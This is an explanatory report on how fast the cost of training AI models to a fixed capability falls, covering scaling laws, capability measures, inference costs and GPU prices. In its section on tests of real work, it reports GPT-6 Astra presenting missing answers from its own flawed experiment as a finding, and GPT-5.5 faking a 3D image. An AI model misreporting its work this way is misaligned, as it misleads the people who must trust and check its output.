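# How fast the cost of training an AI model to a fixed capability level falls

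## Why frontier training costs rise while the cost of past capabilities falls

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT gets its abilities from training, a very long calculation that adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, cost more to train every year, and the largest runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but matching an older model's capabilities costs less every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

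The speed of that fall matters because it sets how long a new capability stays with the few companies that could afford it first.

### What a training run is

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During a training run, computers feed the model a large batch of tokens, compare its prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with new batches, often hundreds of thousands of times.

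The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes two stages of training. Pre-training uses a very large and varied dataset and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it on selected examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Since early 2025, a growing share of the improvement in leading models has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

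The usual unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a simple way to count them. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to change each parameter afterwards takes about twice as much, another 4. With N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is therefore roughly

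C = 6ND

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI training runs, lists 3.1 × 10²³.

The rule leaves out a part of the calculation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, though this part was small in the models that Kaplan and colleagues studied. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N should include only the parameters in use. The rule also describes only pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model may write many long attempts at a problem before a single update, so the amount of compute depends on the number and length of these attempts. Developers publish little about this stage, so compute figures for recent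 models are less certain.

### Performance as a curve

Training compute is a useful yardstick because, over a wide range, adding more of it improves models fairly regularly. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured their loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next token. They found a power law in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, provided the developer divides compute sensibly between model size and data. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. This kind of relationship is called a scaling law, and it explains why developers think in multiples of ten.

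Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller formula to more than 400 training runs:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. The middle term shrinks as the model gains parameters, and the last term shrinks as it sees more tokens. The researchers estimated the constants A, B, α and β from the runs. With a fixed compute budget of 6ND, a larger model must be trained on less data, and some balance between model size and data gives the lowest loss. The common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter.

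Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result against Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters. They used the same compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as many tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. A better training method can therefore get more performance from the same compute, or the same performance from less compute.

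The rule of 20 tokens per parameter only minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Many developers train a smaller model for much longer, because a small model is cheaper to run once it has customers. A released model can therefore have used more training compute than the minimum needed to reach its level.

Scaling laws are also observed patterns that aren't guaranteed to hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local models because different experimental regimes produce different slopes. They predict loss better than they predict usefulness. Bengio and colleagues cite GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it improved about as much as the scaling laws implied. GPT-5 outscored it on a range of tests, probably with less training compute.

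### The rising cost of the frontier

According to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training them has risen more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year, mostly because computing has become cheaper. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 1.49 a year since 2023, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2, close to the growth in compute. This is only a rough check because the periods do not match exactly. Epoch AI's longer record, which starts in 2016 and includes image and game-playing systems, shows spending on large models growing by a factor of 2.4 a year.

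Three models from that record illustrate the pattern. Costs are in 2023 dollars and cover only computing, and the last column shows cost divided by compute.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | Dollars per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 6.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 1.9 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 |

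xAI's Grok 4 took about 1,600 times the compute of GPT-3 and cost about 250 times as much, so the price per operation fell by a factor of about 6.5 in five years, or 1.44 a year. Epoch AI rounds the costs heavily, so the last digit of these two factors means little.

Grok 4's training run is the largest of known size, but some undisclosed runs are probably larger. An outsider's guess in the forum post *model size scaling in 2023 2031* puts one 2026 frontier model, probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At Grok 4's price per operation, such a run would cost about $1.3 billion, within the $1 billion to $10 billion range that Bengio and colleagues expected for the generation after the $500 million runs.

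A single training run also costs much less than a company's total spending on computing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Such totals include the experiments used to develop a model and the computing needed to serve it to customers.

### Why savings do not lower the bill

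AI companies spend more on training even as it becomes more efficient because better models are worth so much to them, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explained in January 2025. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei imagines a curve on which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. An innovation that doubles efficiency shifts the whole curve, so that 40% now costs $5 million and 60% costs $50 million. A company that was ready to spend $100 million could keep the saving, but it usually spends the full sum, or more, on a better model.

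Amodei's claim that efficiency gains never reduce the demand for chips helped his case for export controls on chips, but spending figures since then support the claim.

Pilz and colleagues describe the same shift as two effects. In the access effect, a given capability needs less investment, so more developers can reach it. In the performance effect, a given investment buys more capability, so the largest investors move further ahead. Both follow from the same improvement in efficiency. A small company can therefore match last year's best model while a larger one spends a record amount on training.

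The rise in frontier training costs depends on investors. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may cut their spending sharply if the investment fails to produce revenue. Frontier budgets could then level off while existing methods and chips kept making older capabilities cheap.

### How to calculate the fall

Two things determine the cost of reaching a fixed capability level, meaning a stated score on a stated test:

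dollar cost = FLOP needed for the level × dollars per FLOP

The number of FLOP needed falls when developers find better algorithms, data or training methods. These improvements are called software progress, or, by many researchers, algorithmic progress. Dollars per FLOP fall when chips become cheaper or faster for their price. Training cost is the product of these two quantities, so their yearly improvements multiply. If software progress cuts the FLOP needed to a third each year and hardware progress makes each FLOP 1.49 times cheaper, the cost falls by a factor of 3 × 1.49, or about 4.5, a year.

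The multiplication holds only if each improvement is counted once, under either hardware or software. Pilz and colleagues point out that some advances combine the two. Newer chips, for example, work much faster with less precise numbers, but a developer gains from this only if the training method tolerates the lost precision.

Published estimates come sometimes as a yearly factor and sometimes as a halving time, the number of months in which the cost drops by half. Converting one into the other takes one step. If the cost falls r-fold each year, then after m months it stands at r^(−m/12) of its starting value. Setting that equal to one half gives

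halving time in months = 12 ln 2 / ln r

where ln is the natural logarithm. The ImageNet example shows the formula at work. A fall from $1,000 to $5 is a factor of 200 in four years, or about 3.8 a year, and the cost halved about every 6.3 months.

The next table applies the formula to four yearly factors. Its last column follows a capability that cost $100 million when it was new.

| Yearly fall in cost | Halving time | Cost after three years |
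|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 18 months | $26 million |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | $3.7 million |
| 4.5 times (3 from software, 1.49 from hardware) | 5.6 months | $1.1 million |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | $100,000 |

Differences between estimates of the yearly fall in cost that seem modest become very large as they compound. After three years at the slowest estimated rate, only well-funded companies could afford to train a model to the same capability level, whereas a small research group could afford it at the fastest rate.

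Software progress alone cuts the cost by a factor of 3 a year, halving it every 7.6 months. Hardware progress alone cuts it by a factor of 1.49 a year, halving it about every 21 months. Together they halve it every 5.6 months, a figure that can't be found by adding or averaging the two halving times. Software accounts for nearly three quarters of the combined fall on a log scale, so most of the uncertainty about the total comes from uncertainty about software.

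The rate of software progress is very uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report a range of 2 to 6 times a year. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. Across the essay's range, the cost of training to a fixed capability would halve in anywhere from about two months to a year, even if chips got no cheaper.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of using already trained models at a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen by a factor of about 13 per year since 2023. A model can become much cheaper to use without becoming equally cheaper to train, and only the training cost determines who can build one independently.

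Builders also differ in their resources. A frontier company has unpublished methods and very large clusters of chips, while a university group rents its chips and depends on published methods. A third builder might avoid most of the work by training on the outputs of a stronger model, if it can get them. A single yearly rate of cost decline is unlikely to fit all of them. Estimating who can build a past frontier model, and how soon, requires knowing the rate for each kind of builder.

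## What it means for two models to have the same capability

To estimate any rate of cost decline, researchers compare an older model with a cheaper one that they judge equally capable. They use four main measures of capability: how well a model predicts a fixed text, its score on one test, its score on an index built from many tests, or its success at real work. The choice of measure can change the estimated rate by a factor of ten or more.

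### Loss on a fixed text

Scaling-law researchers compare models by their loss on text outside their training data. By this definition, two models have the same capability if they reach the same loss on the same text. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

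Loss improves smoothly with compute, so it distinguishes two small models that would both fail every question on a hard exam. It also doesn't require anyone to write questions or grade answers. Both properties make it well suited to controlled experiments, such as those Epoch AI describes comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM.

Loss is not a reliable way to compare models trained on different data. A model trained mostly on computer code predicts programs well and novels badly, so which model looks better depends on the text used to test them. Models also split text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Post-training teaches a model to answer questions, but it can also raise the model's loss on ordinary text.

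Small mismatches matter because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Under the power law that Kaplan and colleagues found, the compute needed to reach a given loss is proportional to that loss to the power −20. Suppose two training methods are equally efficient, but the test text happens to resemble the newer model's training data, which lowers its loss by 5%. The older method would need about 2.8 times as much compute (0.95⁻²⁰) to match that loss, so the newer method would seem 2.8 times as efficient.

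### A score on one benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading them. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level, and a score of 75% on it is one fixed capability level. Researchers can use benchmarks to compare models regardless of their training data, and most benchmarks measure what people want a model to do more directly than loss does.

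Each benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable. Likewise, the reasoning models o1 and o3 would both score close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

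The estimated rate of progress also depends on the threshold chosen within a benchmark. In Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier work on image recognition, switching between an easy and a hard accuracy threshold changed the estimate about tenfold. Neither threshold is wrong, but the rate measured at one is a poor guide to the rate at the other.

Developers can also train for a test. In the crudest case, called contamination, the questions and answers end up in the training data. A developer can also give a model extensive practice on similar problems, which raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI's essay on software progress argues that this inflates the measured rates only slightly, because models carry some of their gains over to other tasks.

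In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 4,605 benchmark scores to build a price index for AI services that adjusts for each model's quality, then removed the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.998 between the two versions, but the yearly price trend moved by 0.49 log points, a factor of about 1.6 a year. The trend depends on how far apart the models are as well as on their order, so a stable ranking is weak evidence for a stable rate.

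Some benchmarks also contain errors. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had graded one newly reviewed benchmark as sound and three as flawed, and could not grade four others because they provided too little information.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

A composite index combines many tests to cover a wider range, but old and new models have rarely been tested on the same ones. Ho and colleagues solve this by using models whose tests overlap. If a 2021 model was tested only on an easy test and a 2025 model only on a hard one, a 2023 model tested on both can connect them.

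Their method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model scores 50% when the two are equal. The slope α describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because these provide little overlap. They used a standard fitting program to search for the values of C, D and α that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

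Many sets of values fit equally well. Adding the same amount to every C and D doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving the slopes. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula gives them scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, and 6% and 61% on a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3. A researcher who had only the WinoGrande scores would therefore think the gap in capability was much smaller than one who had only the scores from the harder benchmark.

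The scale's units mean little by themselves, so Ho and colleagues related them to the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The two measures correlate strongly (R² = 0.85), and the fitted relation puts GPT-4 at tasks of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 at about 3 hours. They also used the scale to estimate software progress at roughly sixfold a year, with very wide uncertainty.

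Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. According to Epoch AI (2026), the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a gap of 2 points equals less than two months of progress at the frontier. A gap that small can also be noise, since Epoch AI put the previous version, Fable 5.1, at 164 in one publication and at 166 in another.

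### What one number hides

The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. It still predicts scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks that have more than 40 scores. Its errors follow a pattern, with Claude models scoring higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

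Newer models are just as uneven across fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the overall index and Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, so a developer trying to match it would need a different score in each field.

Capabilities can also be uneven within a single field. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests visual perception with 2,876 items. Accuracy at counting objects stayed between 4.6% and 27.5% even as overall accuracy rose from model to model. GPT-6 Astra trailed the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. Before Astra's results were available, eight models had failed 16% of the items on all three of their tries, so an overall score can rise for some time while particular weaknesses remain.

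An index also depends on the tests that go into it. Ho and colleagues suspect that theirs leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would about double its weight in the index, although the questions would be the same. The index also leaves out speed and price.

### Success on real work

A more direct approach is to give models tasks from actual jobs. To build GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks, OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI then picked 44 occupations with a lot of digital work, and experts wrote 30 tasks for each.

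Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including graphic design, data analysis and research planning. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria the organisation applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over, but at 65% a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. Hong and colleagues count every task as failed.

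One of those failures would be hard to detect with an ordinary benchmark, because an exam with fixed questions doesn't test whether a model can notice that its own experiment is faulty. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities.

Real work is expensive to grade. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that automatic graders share many weaknesses with the models under test. It gives the example of a 3D image that GPT-5.5 faked, which a judge would catch only by opening the design file and inspecting the shapes. Epoch AI's test had only 11 tasks, and nobody has run it on models going back many years. Tests on real work are a good way to check a claim that two models are equal, but they can't yet supply a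 long record of falling training costs.

### Thinking longer instead of training more

None of the four yardsticks accounts for how much computing a model uses to produce an answer, unless the tester sets a limit. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and more steps usually bring higher scores. A model that was cheap to train may therefore match an older one only because it uses more computing per answer.

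Suppose model A has 100 billion parameters and model B has 10 billion, and both were trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, A took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and B took a tenth of that. A answers each exam question in 1,000 tokens, while B needs 20,000 to reach the same score. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, an answer from A takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and one from B takes 4 × 10¹⁴. After about 5.4 billion answers each, the two models have used the same total compute, including training. If the test allowed only 1,000 tokens per answer, B would no longer match A's score.

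Models can differ greatly in how many tokens and how much time they use to reach a score. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) reports that the model leads another composite index, from the company Artificial Analysis, but used 275 million tokens, almost four times the median. An average task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54. Developers sometimes publish a score together with the time it took, which makes comparison easier. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, whereas its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Astra scored higher in less time, so extra thinking time can't explain its lead.

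A good part of the progress on some tests comes from spending more on generating answers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held fixed. Holding the cost fixed made much less difference for competition mathematics and software engineering.

### The price of using a capability

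Gundlach and colleagues also measured how quickly the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest token prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. For the models with the best scores for their price, this cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

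Other researchers get different rates, and much of the difference comes from what they hold fixed. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, break down the average 13-fold annual fall in price by subject and by the age of the capability level. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that the price per token fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the performance milestone. These rates all concern the price of using models, and the table converts them into halving times.

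| Source | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in price | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Lowest score band on GPQA Diamond | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Highest score band on GPQA Diamond | 31 times | 2.4 months |
| Roodman and Bye | Scores on games of skill | 7 to 10 times | 3.6 to 4.3 months |
| Roodman and Bye | Scores on mathematics | 16 to 19 times | 2.8 to 3 months |
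| Roodman and Bye | A level that a model has just reached | 75 times | 1.9 months |
| Roodman and Bye | A level that a model reached two years ago | 4.7 times | 5.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Slowest milestone | 9 times | 3.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Fastest milestone | 900 times | 1.2 months |
| Zhu | Estimated quality, across the market | 2.1 times | 11 months |

On GPQA Diamond alone, the halving time ranges from 2.4 to 16 months depending on the score band chosen. Roodman and Bye suggest that new capabilities get cheaper so quickly partly because the first company to offer one can briefly charge extra, until competitors catch up. Zhu's rate is much lower than the others, probably in part because it covers 3,208 models, including many that were never the cheapest choice. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the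 price per token fell.

None of these rates measures the cost of training. A company can cut the price of an answer by accepting a lower profit or by buying better chips. It can also train a small model for longer than the compute-optimal rule suggests, which can make answers cheaper but training more expensive. In Roodman and Bye's most striking example, the price of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in under 18 months, from $0.30 a question with a version of OpenAI's o3 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna. We can't tell from that drop whether Luna was cheaper to train than o3.

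Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the technical part of the fall. They looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition keeps profits on them low. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they were left with a factor of about 3 a year. This is the yearly fall in the computing needed to answer a question. It is within the range of estimates for training, but the two rates could easily differ.

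### Three hard cases

Small reasoning models trained on a stronger model's worked solutions often equal a large model in mathematics but score much lower on tests of other knowledge. Such a model shows that mathematical ability has become cheaper, which is all that matters to someone who only wants mathematics, but not that the large model has become cheaper to reproduce, since part of the saving comes from leaving out other knowledge. A composite index can hide this difference because it estimates capability from whichever test results are available, so a model with results only on mathematics tests could get a high general score.

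A newer model might match an older one's average score but be less consistent across repeated tries. For example, both could score 90%, with the older model solving the same 90% of the questions every time and the newer one having a 90% chance on each try at each question. Over three tries, the older model would get 90% of the questions right all three times, and the newer one only about 73%.

A model's score on a test depends on how repeated runs are counted. In a small test, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 programming tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 tasks at least once (95%). One task accounts for three of the five failures, and the other two fell on one or two tasks, so the model solved 18 or 19 tasks every time (86% or 90%). The share solved at least once matters to someone who can check the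 results and try again, while a company that runs a model unsupervised needs the share solved every time.

In the third case, two models tie on an index but not on real tasks. This can happen because even the highest index scores don't guarantee acceptable work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave its own tasks to six models. None of them, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for employees. Two models with the same index score could fall short of that standard by very different amounts, so a developer who has matched only another model's score hasn't shown that its own model works equally well.

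Tests on real work don't establish by themselves whether two models have the same capability, because the results depend on which work the testers choose. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, despite its weakness in software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, while Epoch AI tested models on its own work.

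### What a claim of equal capability must state

The claim "This model matches GPT-4 at a hundredth of the training compute" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies a benchmark and a threshold, such as at least 75% on GPQA Diamond. It also sets a limit on inference, such as 10,000 tokens per question for both models or a maximum cost per answer. It either lists the other abilities the cheaper model must match or is restricted to one field. Finally, it defines reliability, for example by requiring a correct answer in at least four of five tries.

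## The price of computing power

Once a developer knows how many FLOP a training run needs, the bill depends on the price of each operation. Most developers train on GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once, which they either buy or rent by the hour. For a renter, the price of an operation is

dollars per FLOP = hourly price / (3,600 × peak speed × utilisation)

Peak speed is the number of operations per second listed on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a training run achieves.

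### From an hourly rate to a bill

Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second on 16-bit numbers. In mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per H100-hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If utilisation is 40% of peak speed, one chip performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, in an hour, so a training run of 10²¹ FLOP takes about 694 chip-hours and costs about $1,900. The same run would cost about $1,270 at 60% utilisation and about $3,800 at 20%.

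At 40% utilisation, the renter pays $1.90 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, about the same as GPT-4's training cost per operation and nearly twice Grok 4's.

Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and larger clusters make this worse. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that engineers have to keep improving their code just to hold utilisation steady as chips get faster and clusters grow. For example, FlashAttention, a way of running part of the Transformer with less memory traffic, made some training setups three times faster. People competing to train a small model quickly got a 9% gain just by updating a software library. Byrnes guesses that a builder who starts with careless code could eventually make it 20 times faster on the same chips.

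A chip's peak speed also depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). At 8 bits, the example run would cost about $950 if utilisation stayed at 40% and the model learned equally well with less precise numbers. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so future chips can save little more this way.

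### What an owner pays for

Epoch AI puts the purchase price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The chip also needs a server, a network and a building. Cheah, in *$2 H100s*, estimated in 2024 that installing and maintaining one H100 in a data centre cost at least $50,000, excluding electricity and cooling. Over five years of continuous use, that comes to at least $1.14 an hour.

Electricity adds little to a chip's hourly cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws 1,000 watts uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour, though cooling costs extra. The chip's useful life matters much more. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip was published a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. An owner who had to recover $50,000 in 2.3 years would need $2.48 an hour. Most owners can rent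 out an older chip for other work, but they should expect lower rents. Cheah calculated that if rents halved over five years, the owner of a new H100 would lose money at a starting rent below $1.65 an hour.

The rental price of a chip depends partly on networking. A run on hundreds of chips needs very fast links between them, while a run on eight can fit in one server. Cheah expected large clusters with fast links to keep renting for at least $2.90 per chip-hour, when small slices of H100 time cost $1 to $2. A small builder whose run fits on a few chips can therefore pay less per operation than a larger one.

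### The trend in chip prices

Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It added up the peak performance of the chips sold in each quarter and divided the total by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 kinds of chip, and the best-selling ones count most.

Performance per dollar grew very unevenly. Until mid-2024 it rose only about 6% a year, because most of the money went on H100s, whose price barely fell. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, made up 79% of spending in the last quarter of 2025. At 2025 prices, they offer 1.8 and 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar.

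The 49% figure is therefore largely due to one change of generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. A forecast for the next few years depends on whether the next generation brings a similar jump.

Epoch AI's older estimate is that performance per dollar has doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, a rise of about 32% a year, which Byrnes rounds to 30%. At 32%, a dollar buys about 4 times as much computing after five years, compared with 7.3 times at the newer estimate of 49%. The older estimate compares successive generations of chips, while the newer one tracks what buyers bought.

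The two also measure speed differently. The newer estimate multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a long-run series built on Epoch AI's data, uses peak speed on 32-bit numbers, although developers now mostly train at lower precision. This difference may explain part of the gap. By the newer method, the GB300 of 2025 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, which also works out to growth of 49% a year.

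Neither measure includes electricity, servers or networking. Both use peak speed, so they also miss any change in utilisation.

Purchase prices also differ between companies. Epoch AI calculates that Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar at the price Google pays its manufacturing partners. Customers who rent these chips also pay Google's margin, which the calculation leaves out.

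### What renters have paid

Most small builders rent chips, and rental prices have not followed the trend in chip prices. The table combines several records of H100 rental prices because each covers only part of the period. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites an index from the data company Silicon Data for 2024 and 2025. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) gives one-year contract prices from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The research company AIMultiple tracks on-demand prices, which customers pay when they rent without a commitment.

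| Date | Dollars per H100-hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.70, rising to over 8 | Market rate during a shortage | Cheah |
| Early 2024 | 2.85 | Rate at several providers | Cheah |
| August 2024 | 1 to 2 | Auctions of small clusters for days or weeks | Cheah |
| September 2024 | 3.06 | Silicon Data index | Crosley |
| June 2025 | 2.36 | Silicon Data index | Crosley |
| October 2025 | 1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
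| March 2026 | 2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2026 | 2.74 | Completed rentals | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | 3.53 | Median advertised rate | EconoTimes |
| November 2026 | 3.92 | On-demand median | AIMultiple |

Only prices of the same kind can safely be compared. The Silicon Data index fell by 23% in nine months, and one-year contract prices then rose by 38% in five months. List prices were still rising in the autumn of 2026. IntuitionLabs (2026) found that the rental company Runpod had raised its H100 price from $3.29 to $3.99 between August and October.

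Before the slump of 2024, start-ups had rushed to sign three- to five-year contracts for computing time at over $4 an hour to train their own models. Cheah explains that many then found it cheaper to adapt free models and resold the time they no longer needed just as delayed shipments of new chips arrived.

In early 2026 demand recovered faster than supply, largely because of AI agents, which use far more computing power than simple chatbots. By March, SemiAnalysis found that half the providers it asked for 64 H100s or similar chips had none left. AI companies were renewing their contracts on old chips, which kept those chips off the market.

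Shortages of parts made this worse. AI chips need a fast kind of memory that only three companies make in quantity, and Epoch AI describes it as perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC combines this memory with the processor in one package, so a delay in either part holds up the finished chip. Ordinary memory became scarce too, and in early 2026 contract prices for two common types were on course to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some rental companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. Electricity is also a limit, because a finished chip is useless until a data centre has the power to run it.

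Chip rental prices may now be falling again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in late 2026.

The price of using AI fell in 2026 even as the price of renting computing power rose. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

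### Why small builders miss part of the gain

Renting an H100 cost $2.85 an hour in early 2024 and $2.74 in October 2026, although the 49% trend implies that the price should have fallen to about a third. Newer chips offer more performance per dollar, but renters get less of the improvement than buyers. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB300 costs about $42,000, or 1.6 times as much as an H100, and has about 3.8 times the peak performance. AIMultiple's November median rental price for the closely related B300 is $9.32 an hour, 2.4 times the H100's. Switching from an H100 therefore gives a renter about 1.6 times the peak performance per dollar, and a buyer 2.3 times.

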